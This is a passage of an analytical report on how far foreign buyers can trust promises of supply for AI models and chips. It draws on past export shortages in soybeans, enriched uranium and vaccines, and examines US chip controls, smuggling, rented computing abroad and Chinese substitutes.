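If a government restricted a model over a jailbreak that scored low on all four, a buyer could reasonably suspect another motive. A score from an allied testing institute would be more useful to foreign buyers than one from the developer.

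Officials' own explanations are weaker evidence, because officials can give the same explanation whatever their motives. Fortune (2026) reports that when the government restored Mythos 5 to selected organisations, a Commerce Department spokesman said it had worked to keep America "the global leader in AI while safeguarding our security". An official who wanted to hold allies back could have said this as easily as one who feared an attack. Anthropic's apology to its customers on 12 June is weak evidence too. Refunds or free help with moving to another model would have been stronger evidence for those customers, because Anthropic would have had to pay for them.

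A buyer can add such details to the calculation one at a time. Suppose that, after a developer repairs the fault, a committed government lifts its restriction within a month in 90 per cent of cases and an uncommitted one in 60 per cent. That is a ratio of 1.5 in favour of commitment. The odds after the alarm were 1.33 to 1 against, and they now become

1.33 / 1.5 = 0.89,

so the probability that the promise was not meant falls from 57 to 47 per cent. On these numbers, an order that ended as quickly as the one in June would leave an ally about where it started. An ally that then saw American organisations regain access first would have reason to move back in the other direction.

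A buyer can multiply ratios like this only if each detail adds separate information. For example, haste may explain both a lack of notice and a lack of criteria, so an ally that counted them as two independent signs of bad faith would become too suspicious.

### When a firm cannot keep its promise

A lawful order backed by prison sentences is evidence about the government, but a firm's compliance with it reveals almost nothing about the firm. If 99 per cent of committed developers and nearly 100 per cent of uncommitted ones would obey, the likelihood ratio is about 1, and compliance barely helps to distinguish them. Anthropic's compliance on 12 June therefore gave the bank in Warsaw no reason to trust the company less. Anthropic disagreed publicly with the order while obeying it, and said it was working to restore access. The public disagreement is slightly better evidence of commitment,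 since criticising a government that was also a customer and a regulator carried some risk, but Anthropic also had a commercial reason to reassure its users.

The bank learns more from the choices the order left to the developer. It can ask whether the developer cut off more people than the order required, whether it had any alternative, how soon it told customers, and which of them it restored first once the law allowed. If a firm has promised to contest such orders, as Microsoft has in Europe, failing to do so breaks that promise.

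A supplier can also regain the ability to serve customers before it resumes service. After the government lifted the controls on 30 June, any further delay in restoring Mythos 5 to Anthropic's foreign partners was at least partly the company's decision, though Anthropic had just received one letter and might reasonably have feared another. OpenAI had even more freedom when it limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request, so its decision is better evidence of how it weighs foreign customers against good relations with Washington.

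Woodward and Rogoyski think that assurances about AI are harder to believe than those about satellite navigation, because private firms own the models and have legal duties to shareholders and creditors as well as to their government. The bank needs both the firm and the government to keep supply going. If it expects the government to permit access through 80 per cent of security alarms, and the firm to deliver in 95 per cent of the cases where it may, its chance of keeping the model is

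0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76.

A perfectly reliable firm would raise this only to 80 per cent.

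## What earlier shortages showed about supply promises

The probabilities in these calculations are invented, but governments have faced real shortages after promising to supply foreign buyers. Three well-documented shortages involved soybeans in 1973, enriched uranium in 1974 and Covid-19 vaccines in 2021. Each account below includes exporters that kept delivering, because listing only broken promises would make every supplier look unreliable.

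### Soybeans, 1973

In the early 1970s, Japan bought about nine-tenths of its imported soybeans from the United States, for food and animal feed. No treaty guaranteed these supplies. Japanese buyers had contracts with private exporters, and American officials had spent months urging them to buy more. On 20 June 1973 the Agriculture Secretary, Earl Butz, told the American ambassador to Japan that export licensing was "only in the thinking stage". He felt that the Japanese would avoid undue hardship if licensing were imposed, according to *U.S. Actions Needed To Cope With Commodity Shortages*, a 1974 report by GAO, Congress's audit office.

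A week later, the Commerce Department banned all exports of soybeans, cottonseed and their products. On 2 July it replaced the ban with licences that let exporters ship half of the undelivered balance on each soybean contract and 40 per cent on each soybean meal contract. It lifted the last controls on 1 October.

Soybean supplies were tight, but nobody knew how tight. Popula's *Nixon and the Shoyu Shokku* (2018) reports that soybean futures almost reached $13 a bushel on 22 June, more than three times the price a year earlier. Until that month, the Agriculture Department had maintained that there would be enough for everyone. It changed its view after a two-week-old reporting system showed soybean exports running 6 per cent above its estimates and meal exports 27 per cent above.

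Those figures probably overstated demand. About a fifth of the reported contracts named no final destination, and exporters could cancel them without penalty. The department thought traders had overbought because they feared controls, and that many of these orders would never ship. Some officials also blamed the government's freeze on meat and poultry prices, which they thought had pushed soybeans into the export market, where prices were higher.

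The controls held back less than a halving of contracts suggests. By 13 June, exporters had shipped or sold 519 million bushels of soybeans for the crop year ending in August, and the cut kept 33 million of them at home:

33 / 519 ≈ 6 per cent.

Every foreign country faced the same percentage cut, and Japan, South Korea, Poland, Israel and Haiti were among those that reported severe effects. American users faced no such limit. A Senate subcommittee later recommended that a country restricting exports should also reduce its own consumption in reasonable proportion. The US government gave its customers no warning and left the State Department out of the final decision. Henry Kissinger, about to become Secretary of State, told the Senate in September that officials had not fully considered the effect on Japan.

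Even so, Japan bought more American soybeans in 1973 than in 1972. Lipovsky, Grant and colleagues (1983), in *U.S. Embargoes on Agricultural Exports*, a study for the US International Trade Commission, give its imports by source:

| Japan's soybean imports, thousand tonnes | United States | China | Brazil | American share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 3,126 | 254 | 0 | 92% |
| 1973 | 3,210 | 226 | 185 | 88% |
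| 1974 | 2,924 | 232 | 82 | 90% |
| 1978 | 4,143 | 80 | 2 | 97% |
| 1982 | 4,196 | 112 | 0 | 97% |

China and Brazil kept exporting to Japan in the year of the embargo, but together they supplied only 411,000 tonnes, about 11 per cent of what Japan imported. Japan had reason to distrust the United States after 1973 but bought a larger share of its imports from there anyway, probably because no other country had several million tonnes to sell.

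Japan tried to change that by helping to finance soybean processing in Brazil and, from 1979, farming in the Cerrado, Brazil's inland savannah. The American share of world exports of soybeans and soybean products fell from 80 per cent in 1973/74 to 61 per cent in 1982/83, although the quantity rose by more than half. It is hard to say how much of this loss the 1973 embargo caused, because South American farmers had other reasons to expand, and in 1980 the United States stopped most farm exports to the Soviet Union over its invasion of Afghanistan. American exporters told the Trade Commission that the 1980 embargo did more damage. Mitsuishi (2014), in *Export Restriction on Grains*, reviewed official American reports on five restrictions between 1973 and 1980 and concluded that the restrictions were costly and reduced the country's credibility as a stable supplier.

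Buyers also obtained firmer promises. In 1975 Butz and his Japanese counterpart agreed on a target of 14 million tonnes of American grain and soybeans a year for three years. That agreement was informal, but Congress later protected export contracts by law. Since January 1983 a president may not stop farm exports that were contracted before an embargo and are due for delivery within 270 days, except in war or a national emergency. That rule would have protected the contracts that the Commerce Department cut in 1973.

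The 1975 grain agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union had a clause that let the United States stop sales when American supplies were short. By 1983 the Soviet Union had signed supply agreements with Canada, Argentina and Brazil, and it made the United States drop the clause from their next agreement.

### Enriched uranium, 1974

Most nuclear reactors need enriched uranium, in which the share of the isotope uranium-235 has been raised from 0.7 per cent to about 3 per cent. In 1974 only the United States enriched uranium for foreign customers on a large scale, in three plants belonging to its Atomic Energy Commission. Its agreements with other governments promised them "equitable access" to the plants. American officials had told Congress and foreign governments that this meant first come, first served, according to a 1975 GAO report.

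In 1973 the commission began to require customers to order eight years before their first delivery. It gave those who would need fuel between mid-1978 and mid-1982 until 30 June 1974 to sign. At the end of May its Brussels office expected orders for seven European reactors, but 33 requests arrived by the deadline. The commission measured its capacity by the power of the reactors that it could keep fuelled. Signed contracts covered 273,000 megawatts and pending requests another 91,000:

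273,000 + 91,000 = 364,000.

Even with changes to the plants, the commission could supply only about 320,000. It suspended new contracts in June. An official later told the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, that rules approved by Congress let the commission sell only what the three existing plants could produce.

No reactor ran out of fuel as a result. The shortage was of space in the order book for deliveries at least four years away, and much of the expected demand never appeared. In 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission forecast that American nuclear capacity would grow from 14,700 megawatts to 1.2 million by 2000, but in 2000 it was below 100,000. The new rules also required customers to commit long before they could know what they needed. *Nuclear Fuel Assurance* (Neff and Jacoby, 1979) reports that by 1975 so many customers wanted to postpone deliveries that the government let them.

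The commission had 15 domestic and 78 foreign requests waiting, under a rule that rewarded early orders. A strict queue would have given firm contracts to 14 of the 15 American reactors and 25 of Japan's 27, but to only one of 33 in Western Europe. After consulting the State Department, the commission took six firm contracts from Japan and gave five to France, West Germany and Spain, which had ordered later. The sixth went to Puerto Rico, so that every domestic customer had one. In the end, all 15 domestic requests but only 33 of the 78 foreign ones led to firm contracts. During the suspension, the commission also signed provisional contracts for reactors in Egypt, Israel and Iran because President Nixon had promised them fuel.

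The other 45 foreign customers received conditional offers, which depended on American regulators allowing power stations to reuse plutonium as fuel. On 6 August, three days before he resigned, Nixon promised that the United States would supply these customers whatever the regulators decided. His successors never had to keep the promise on any significant scale, because customers signed only 27 of the conditional contracts and later ended 25 of them. The remaining two, both South Korean, became firm contracts.

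The United States kept supplying customers with existing contracts, which covered 99 foreign reactors. Foreign buyers paid $381 million of the $542 million that the commission earned from enrichment in the 1974 financial year, though $270 million of their payments came from an unusual advance sale to Japan. Since 1970, the Soviet Union had also been signing contracts with European companies for deliveries between 1974 and 1990.

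European governments had started to build their own uranium enrichment capacity before the United States stopped taking new orders. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands set up Urenco in 1970, and the French-led Eurodif followed in 1972. Neff and Jacoby conclude that the halt damaged confidence in the United States and sped up commitments to these suppliers.

Buyers took a long time to end their dependence on a single American supplier, and many still bought from it afterwards. A British minister told Parliament in 1980 that Urenco could produce about 460 tonnes of "separative work" a year, the standard measure of enrichment (Hansard (1980)). That was less than 2 per cent of what the US Atomic Energy Commission had expected from its three plants after improvements. By 1990, according to Nuclear Engineering International, most of the world's utilities could buy from four large producers.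 The magazine also reported that the American producer still won about 41 per cent of new long-term sales in 1998 and early 1999.

### New conditions and fuel banks

In 1978 the United States began taking orders again, under a more flexible contract. That year Congress also passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which made American nuclear exports to countries without nuclear weapons depend on international inspection of all their nuclear facilities. The condition applied to existing customers too. The United States had agreed in 1963 to fuel India's Tarapur power station for thirty years. India, which had tested a nuclear device in 1974, refused the inspections, and after a last disputed shipment France took over the supply in the early 1980s. The United States had changed the terms of an intergovernmental agreement for a serious security reason and without any shortage, but India still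 lost the supplier it had been promised.

Canada tightened its export conditions in 1977 and withheld uranium that Japan and others had already contracted to buy. Neff and Jacoby point out that such interruptions did little immediate harm because most countries with large nuclear programmes had enough uranium in stock or in processing to run for three to six years without new deliveries. That gave them time to negotiate or find another seller.

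Governments have since created fuel banks, which are reserves of enriched uranium for countries that lose their normal supply for political reasons. Russia has held 120 tonnes at Angarsk in Siberia since 2010. The United States set aside about 230 tonnes made from surplus weapons material. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has owned 90 tonnes in Kazakhstan since 2019, roughly enough to fill one large reactor. To buy from the IAEA's reserve, a government must pay the market price, comply with its inspection agreement and show that it cannot buy fuel in the ordinary way.

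The IAEA's bank is the best protected against a change in one government's policy, because an international organisation owns the fuel. However, the bank is in Kazakhstan, which has no direct outlet to the ocean, and the IAEA's transit agreements for it are with Russia and China. The bank could help one country through a dispute, but not a dozen at once. No country drew on it in its first few years. This may be because the bank deters cut-offs, or only because the market worked.

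### Covid-19 vaccines, 2021

COVAX was an international programme for buying vaccines jointly and sharing them fairly. Its organisers promised two billion doses in 2021, enough to protect about 20 per cent of the population in each participating country. But the governments that paid for COVAX could still buy directly from manufacturers, and no rule required governments or manufacturers to put COVAX's orders first.

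COVAX relied heavily on the Serum Institute of India, which made AstraZeneca's vaccine under licence. The institute had supplied 28 million doses by late March 2021, and COVAX expected up to 90 million more in March and April. Then reported infections in India rose to more than 400,000 a day by the start of May. The Indian government held back exports to vaccinate its own people, without announcing a formal ban. By mid-April India had sent about 66 million doses abroad, including gifts and commercial sales. Its deliveries to COVAX resumed only in late November, eight months after the pause began.

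The European Union also restricted exports but stopped very few. AstraZeneca delivered about 30 million doses to it in the first quarter, while the Union said the company had promised 120 million. From 30 January manufacturers needed permission to export vaccines they had sold to the Union in advance. By 24 March authorities had approved 380 requests, covering 43 million doses for 33 countries, and refused one, for about 250,000 AstraZeneca doses bound for Australia. The scheme ran until the end of 2021. By October manufacturers had exported more than a billion doses from the Union, though only about 87 million of the Union's doses had reached poorer countries through COVAX. China, by its own government's count, supplied about two billion doses to other countries that year.

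A supplier could also keep vaccines at home without a formal export ban. The United States had none, but its contracts gave it first claim on the output of American factories, and few doses left the country in the first months of 2021.

There was a real shortage of Covid vaccines, because almost every country wanted them before factories could make enough. Rich countries made it worse for others by ordering more than seven billion doses for 1.2 billion people, almost six each. This was sensible insurance early on, when nobody knew which vaccines would work. By mid-2021 several had proved effective, but governments gave up few of their surplus orders. COVAX missed its target by about half, delivering its billionth dose in January 2022. By then 72 per cent of people in Western Europe were fully vaccinated, compared with 4 per cent in West Africa.

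The vaccine shortage ended as production rose and more people acquired some immunity through infection. In *How Can We Prevent a Resurgence of Vaccine Nationalism?*, Shao (2025) argues that any government would put its own population first in a pandemic, so the remedy is to prevent scarcity rather than condemn governments. If this is right, an export restriction is weak evidence about the government that imposes it. But Europe's large vaccine exports suggest that governments under similar pressure can behave quite differently.

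Buyers looked for other sources. COVAX signed contracts with two Chinese manufacturers in July 2021, and the World Health Organization backed a centre in South Africa to teach other countries to make mRNA vaccines, with at least 15 production sites planned. Shao warns that these factories will struggle to survive between pandemics as the market shrinks. Aspen, a South African company, obtained a licence in March 2022 to sell its own brand of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine across Africa. Two months later it had received no orders. African governments had strongly supported local production, but donated doses were plentiful by then.

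### When one restriction leads to another

A country that restricts exports also affects people who never bought from it. In 2007 and 2008, as world food prices rose, India and Vietnam limited rice exports to keep rice affordable at home. Their foreign customers turned to other sellers, which raised the price further and gave other governments a reason to protect their own consumers. Importing countries also pushed the price up by cutting tariffs, which let their people keep buying as the world price rose.

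In *Export Restrictions and Price Insulation During Commodity Price Booms* (2012), the economists Will Martin and Kym Anderson estimated that export restrictions and importers' tariff cuts together caused 45 per cent of the increase in the world rice price between 2006 and 2008, and almost 30 per cent of the increase for wheat. They compared domestic with world prices to measure how far governments had shielded their markets, then calculated how much the world price had to rise to balance supply and demand again. The estimates depend on assumptions about how strongly farmers and consumers respond to prices.

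Thailand, the largest rice exporter, kept selling in 2008, exporting about 10 million tonnes, roughly a third of world trade. Its customers could get rice, but they paid far more than a year before, partly because India and Vietnam had restricted their exports. A promise to keep supplying therefore gives limited protection if it doesn't cover the price.

### What three cases can support

| | Soybeans, 1973 | Enriched uranium, 1974 | Vaccines, 2021 |
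|---|---|---|---|
| What was promised | Private contracts and official encouragement to buy | "Equitable access", understood as first come, first served | Two billion doses through COVAX in 2021 |
| Was the shortage real? | Partly; supplies were tight, but the order figures were unreliable | In the order book, but not in fuel | Yes, and large advance orders made it worse for poorer countries |
| Who was cut off? | All foreign buyers, by the same percentage | 45 foreign requests without firm contracts | Mainly poorer countries that relied on COVAX and India |
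| How long did it last? | About three months | About two months for pending requests; four years for new orders | About eight months for India's deliveries to COVAX |
| Did buyers change supplier for good? | Japan did not; Brazil gained sales elsewhere | Partly; Europe built its own plants and many buyers spread their orders | Little so far; new factories lack steady orders |

Buyers seldom left a large supplier after it restricted supply, even when they resented the restriction. Japan had nowhere else to buy enough soybeans, and Europe needed years to build the uranium enrichment plants it had already planned. Continued purchases after a cut-off are therefore weak evidence that the buyer still trusts the supplier. New investment in other sources is better evidence of lost trust, but only if it began after the cut-off.

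The harm from a restriction also depends on how long the buyer can wait, not just on how long the restriction lasts, so the buyer's reserves mattered at least as much as the supplier's good faith. A nuclear power station could run on stocks for years, while an unvaccinated nurse could catch Covid-19 the next day.

These three cases cannot show how often suppliers break their promises. They are well known because something went wrong, and official investigators rarely write long reports about years when exports continued as usual. The American government was the supplier in two of them, so they may be better evidence of how it behaves than of how suppliers behave in general. No one recorded which officials had meant their promises, and the likelihood ratios require that information. A proper estimate would start with a list of shortages chosen before anyone checked what the exporters did,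 and would count the exporters that kept delivering as carefully as those that stopped.

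## Smuggling, rented computing and Chinese substitutes

The United States wrote its chip controls to keep computing power from China, a rival, so their success depends on how much China gets anyway. Chinese companies can get around the controls by buying smuggled chips, renting chips in other countries, or using chips designed in China. Analysts compare these sources in "H100 equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100 chips (a 2022 model) that would do the same work.

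The Institute for Progress, which wants tighter controls, puts China's total computing power at 4.6 million H100 equivalents now and 8.8 million in 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. The total includes Chinese-made, legally imported, smuggled and rented chips. Earlier, in April 2026, two writers for the newsletter ChinaTalk separately estimated about 2.8 million, one from the supply of chips and the other from what Chinese models need. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* claims confidence in that figure only to within an order of magnitude.

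### Smuggled chips

Smugglers typically order servers through a company in a country such as Malaysia, tell the seller that the servers will stay there, and then send them on to China. Nobody records these deliveries. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist made the best-known estimate in June 2025 for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute. From reported deals and other indirect evidence, they inferred that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

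The Financial Times took a narrower approach in July 2025. Its reporters used sales contracts, company filings and interviews to trace at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips that had reached China in three months. Chinese resellers were asking roughly half a million dollars for a server with eight B200 chips. If buyers had spent the whole sum on such servers, they would have got

1,000,000,000 / 500,000 × 8 = 16,000 chips.

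A B200 scores about 2.3 times as high as an H100 on the export rules' measure, so this comes to about 36,000 H100 equivalents a quarter, or about 145,000 a year. That is close to Grunewald and Fist's middle figure, but the two figures cover different periods, and the newspaper counted only sales it could document.

Court cases provide a minimum, because they cover only the smugglers whom investigators caught. In December 2025 American prosecutors announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty over a scheme to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. In March 2026 they charged three people connected with the server maker Supermicro, including a co-founder, over about $2.5 billion of servers sold to a company in South-East Asia. They allege that at least $510 million of these servers went on to China within a few weeks in spring 2025. That is about 8,000 chips at the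 resellers' price. If the allegation is true, the lowest estimate is probably too low, because one group moved nearly as many chips in a few weeks as that estimate gives for all smugglers in the previous year.

Trade statistics are limited evidence of smuggling, because large companies often receive their invoices in one country and their goods in another. Nvidia reported that Singapore accounted for 22 per cent of its global revenue, but only 1 per cent of the chips were for use there, according to 2025 figures in The Straits Times' *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*. This billing practice explains most of the gap.

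Some researchers look for traces of the hardware in the finished models. According to Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, said in November 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which American companies may not sell to China. Even if DePue is right, a trace in the model can't show whether a company smuggled the chips or rented them.

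### What the Megaspeed case shows about enforcement

Megaspeed, a Singapore company, bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips over two years, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) reports that the company is suspected of diverting chips to China. Megaspeed denies this.

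Several governments have looked for the chips without settling the matter. Singapore began investigating Megaspeed in February 2025 over possible false declarations about servers. Its officials learned only around June that BIS was also interested in the company, when it asked to inspect goods and documents there. CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions* reports that they then sought help from the American authorities and Supermicro, and that the digital minister, Josephine Teo, said Supermicro had given them very little.

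A senior Indonesian official told The Straits Times that police had searched the local subsidiary at the FBI's request and found server racks but no processors. The police confirmed the request but said they had not searched the subsidiary, according to The Business Times' *Indonesia assesses impact of new US chip controls on data centre investment* (2026). Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told reporters he had seen no documents showing that data-centre tenants had re-exported chips (Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*).

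Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said several American agencies, including his own, had wanted to blacklist Megaspeed. The Commerce Department had not done so. Senator Maria Cantwell demanded to know why the department had failed to act after a classified warning about the company in May 2026, according to UA.News' *US tightens controls on AI technology exports* (2026).

None of this proves that Megaspeed smuggled anything, but it shows how little an export licence system can do after delivery if officials don't know where the chips are and can't agree on how much suspicion justifies action. Megaspeed could also sell computing to Chinese companies more simply, by renting them chips that stayed in Malaysia.

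### Renting chips in other countries

Chinese companies began to rent American chips abroad when they could no longer buy the best ones. Carnegie Endowment (2026) finds that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in South-East Asia. They could also have rented chips in the United States, but the US government can gather intelligence more easily there, both legally and practically.

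Singh reports the Institute for Progress estimate that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. The underlying figures are about 1 million H100 equivalents out of 4.6 million, and 2.8 million out of 8.8 million:

1.0 / 4.6 ≈ 22 per cent, and 2.8 / 8.8 ≈ 32 per cent.

The institute made the 2027 forecast before the November rule, so it describes what Chinese companies might have rented without new restrictions.

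In April ChinaTalk estimated that rented chips supplied more than a third of China's computing, and in November it lowered its estimate to about a fifth after building a new model. But rented chips tend to be in larger clusters than Chinese ones, which makes them more useful for training. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* therefore estimates that they provide a third of the computing China can use for its most advanced models.

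All these estimates are limited by missing data about tenants. The investment firm Natixis calculated that customers or owners linked to China account for 32 per cent of live data-centre capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. If every tenant it could not identify were Chinese, the share would be 63 per cent. The Business Times' *US chip controls to hit Asean data centre boom* gives shares above 45 per cent for Malaysia and Thailand and about 15 per cent for Singapore. These figures cover all data centres, many of which have few AI chips.

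### What the November 2026 rule requires

BIS released its remote-access rule on 16 November 2026. WilmerHale notes that the announcement, unusually, credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule and directing BIS to issue it. The rule restricts several stages of the supply chain, with different exemptions for each.

| What the rule covers | Who needs a licence | Who is exempt |
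|---|---|---|
| Five countries | Anyone sending advanced chips or servers to or within Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil | Recipients with an American headquarters or ultimate parent, if the supplier reports each month |
| Data centres outside the United States | Anyone who knowingly supplies or uses chips to give companies from China or other embargoed countries more than the permitted computing power | Data centres that serve those companies only with systems for recommending products or content, if BIS receives a report |
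| Existing rental services | Data centres that already provide a "significant volume" of computing to such companies | The same recommendation systems |
| Chip factories | Anyone transferring certain advanced chips made for a designer whom BIS has neither approved nor authorised | Approved and authorised designers |

BIS decides each application for the five countries individually. It considers American security, the quality of the country's export controls and how well its officials cooperate with BIS, according to National Law Review. If the recipient is an American company such as Amazon or Microsoft, the supplier needs no licence but must send BIS a monthly report listing the companies involved, the chips, the quantity and the destination.

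The data-centre control covers chips anywhere in the world once they have left the United States, and it has no exemption for American operators. Amazon can bring chips into Malaysia without a licence, but it needs one to rent large numbers of them to ByteDance there. A data centre in Virginia can rent chips to ByteDance without a licence because they haven't left the country. ChinaTalk expects the government to close that gap.

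The limit on computing power is low. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 758 H100s, or five racks with 72 B200s each, would exceed it. The abandoned diffusion rule would have let a single customer buy more than twice as much computing power each year without a licence. Operators can't get under the limit by dividing a customer's work among several sites, because BIS counts linked data centres together.

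The seller of the chips must now obtain records of how the data centre checks who owns or controls its customers. If the data centre refuses or can't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knew of the forbidden use, unless the seller resolves the doubt before delivery. The control also covers indirect service, so a Singapore company can't rent the chips to train a model for a Chinese company.

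Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days from 19 November, or until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. If they continue without one, they may lose access to future American exports. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that the rule does not define "significant volume", but says the term probably includes anything above the general limit.

BIS also reinterpreted its requirement, in force since 2023, that companies get a licence to export advanced chips "for an entity" with a Chinese parent. It now maintains that this always covered chips in a third country if a Chinese company remotely used more than half the data centre's computing power. Holland & Knight reports that BIS is asking companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Many had believed they were acting lawfully. Nvidia may have anticipated this interpretation, because it already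 required its cloud partners to limit Chinese business to 49 per cent of their services, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*.

If a government tolerates evasion, the United States may restrict imports from that country, control other kinds of chips or lower the country's standing in the export rules, as Diario de Pernambuco's *EUA restringem exportação de chips de IA para o Brasil* (2026) reports.

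### How the five countries responded

None of the five governments announced that it would defy the rule. The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* reports that Malaysia's second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, promised to comply and said talks with Washington were under way. Malaysia has required permits for American AI chips leaving the country since July 2025, and it now plans to make data centres declare the chips that American export controls cover. The trade ministry doesn't yet know which operators serve customers in China, because they haven't had to disclose it, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). Operators that rent out only space and power may not know who uses the chips either.

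Singapore offered more practical help. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said his government does not enforce other countries' export controls but could help with American checks and would act against companies that used Singapore to evade the controls. A day after the announcement, Teo and Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, agreed to work on arrangements for "trusted access" to American technology (CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements*).

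Thailand promised to act against data centres that re-export chips. Its vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, warned that new projects might be unable to finish construction without American approval. Indonesia said it was studying the effect on investment. Brazil set up a task force, and its software industry association complained that the rule could create unequal competition between Brazilian companies and the subsidiaries of American ones, according to Exame's *Por que o Brasil entrou na lista dos EUA* (2026). China, whose companies were the real target, condemned the rule and indicated that it might retaliate (The Thaiger's *Thailand among five countries facing new US AI chip restrictions*).

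The Brazilian complaint has substance. A company in São Paulo can rent computing from an American cloud provider that needs no licence for its chips, while a competing Brazilian provider must wait for BIS to approve each purchase. The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* describes the same two-tier market in Singapore. American officials can more easily check and punish an American company, which is a plausible security reason for the exemption. But the exemption also encourages these countries to rent computing that an American company can switch off, instead of owning chips themselves.

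The rule quickly reduced supplies to buyers who were not involved in serving China. By 26 November Nvidia had told Dell, Supermicro and other partners not to deliver AI servers to Thailand, Malaysia, Singapore or Indonesia while it worked out how to comply. The Thaiger's *Nvidia pauses AI server shipments to Thailand over US export rule* reports that it was unclear whether the pause was temporary and that Washington had not explained how cloud companies should apply for licences. A delay can be expensive for an operator with large debts. Natixis cites an estimate that an operator that borrowed most of the money for a cluster of B200s must rent it out about 80 per cent of the time to cover its monthly costs.

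### The H200s that China hardly received

While BIS was preparing to restrict chip rentals, Chinese companies could in principle buy the H200 legally. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* mentions a reported limit of 75,000 chips per licensed customer. Few of the chips arrived, because Beijing's import limits left about 600,000 in Hong Kong and Nvidia stopped its licensed shipments in November.

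An H200 has the same processing score as an H100, though more memory. The chips in Hong Kong would therefore count as 600,000 H100 equivalents, or about 13 per cent of the Institute for Progress's total for China. BIS had approved the sales but the Chinese government blocked them, so American controls did not keep the chips out. If Beijing lifted the block, China could gain a great deal of computing power without smuggling or renting chips.

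### What China can make itself

Huawei makes the leading Chinese alternative, the Ascend series. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, writes that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. He adds that the Ascend 950PR, a 2026 chip, still lags behind Nvidia's H100.

Huawei also makes far fewer chips. Feith cites an Institute for Progress estimate that its 2026 output will equal between 62,000 and 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips, compared with 6.89 million for the United States. On the export rules' measure, a B300 counts for about 3.4 H100s, so Huawei's output would be

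62,000 × 3.4 ≈ 210,000 to 160,000 × 3.4 ≈ 545,000

Even the higher figure, measured in H100 equivalents, is only about half of what Chinese companies were renting abroad. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates that the chips Huawei makes this year will have less than 4 per cent of the computing power of those Nvidia delivers, according to ServerNews.

Epoch considers a shortage of high-bandwidth memory the main obstacle to making more Chinese AI chips. The United States has restricted exports of this memory to China since December 2024, and Chinese companies are only beginning to make their own in quantity. China may therefore have silicon for more Huawei Ascend chips than it has the memory to complete. Controls on memory and chipmaking machines may limit Chinese substitutes more than any control on finished chips.

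Chinese designers have also used factories abroad. In 2024 investigators found silicon made by TSMC in processors from Huawei, which was on the Entity List. TSMC had apparently made it for another Chinese customer. The November rule makes this harder, because a factory can no longer clear such a chip for a Chinese designer just by certifying what it can do.

Huawei partly makes up for weaker chips by joining thousands of them into one system. It says it has put more than a thousand of its Atlas 900 systems into operation and will release its Ascend 960DT training chip in early 2027, nine months ahead of schedule. Because Huawei is selling these products, a leading Chinese model trained on its hardware would be better evidence of progress than its own claims. DeepSeek plans to use Ascend 950 chips as the main platform for its V5 model in 2027. Other large Chinese companies still depend heavily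 on Nvidia's CUDA software. Most of their training code is written for it, so they would have to rewrite much of that code to switch.

### Have the controls slowed Chinese models?

The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much computing for training AI as China, but that the best Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind. According to *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026), the institute calculates from past scores on a capabilities index that a sixteenfold advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. It thinks Chinese developers make up roughly half of that lead by distilling American models.

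These figures allow a rough estimate of what the November rule could achieve. Sixteenfold is four doublings, so each doubling of the American advantage would be worth

13 / 4 = 3.25 months.

Suppose Chinese developers lost all their rented chips, and with them a third of the computing that they can use for frontier models. The American advantage would grow by a factor of 1.5, which is 0.58 of a doubling:

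0.58 × 3.25 ≈ 1.9 months.

ChinaTalk estimates that the rule is worth six months, but it measures the lead in computing power. If China's computing power grows from 4.6 million to 8.8 million H100 equivalents in a year, replacing a lost third would take about seven and a half months at that rate. A country may need most of a year to rebuild its supply of chips yet fall only two months further behind in models, so both results can be right. The two-month figure assumes that every doubling of computing power matters equally and that developers don't move their remaining chips from serving customers to training. Distillation could reduce that figure further.

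Nobody can observe how good Chinese models would be without the controls. American companies led before the first chip rule in October 2022, so the controls can't have caused the whole gap between American and Chinese models. American companies also have much more money. Heffernan cites a Goldman Sachs projection that the largest American cloud companies will spend about $764 billion on infrastructure in 2026, compared with $102 billion for China's largest technology companies. The controls may have caused part of that difference, because a Chinese company that can't buy the best chips has less reason to raise money for them.

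Chinese developers may also have goals other than building the largest models. In written testimony to the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, Kyle Chan says the industry concentrates on efficient models, wide adoption and uses in the physical world. He attributes this to a shortage of computing and capital and to Beijing's priorities. If he is right, a comparison of the largest American and Chinese models partly reflects a choice that China would have made even without export controls.

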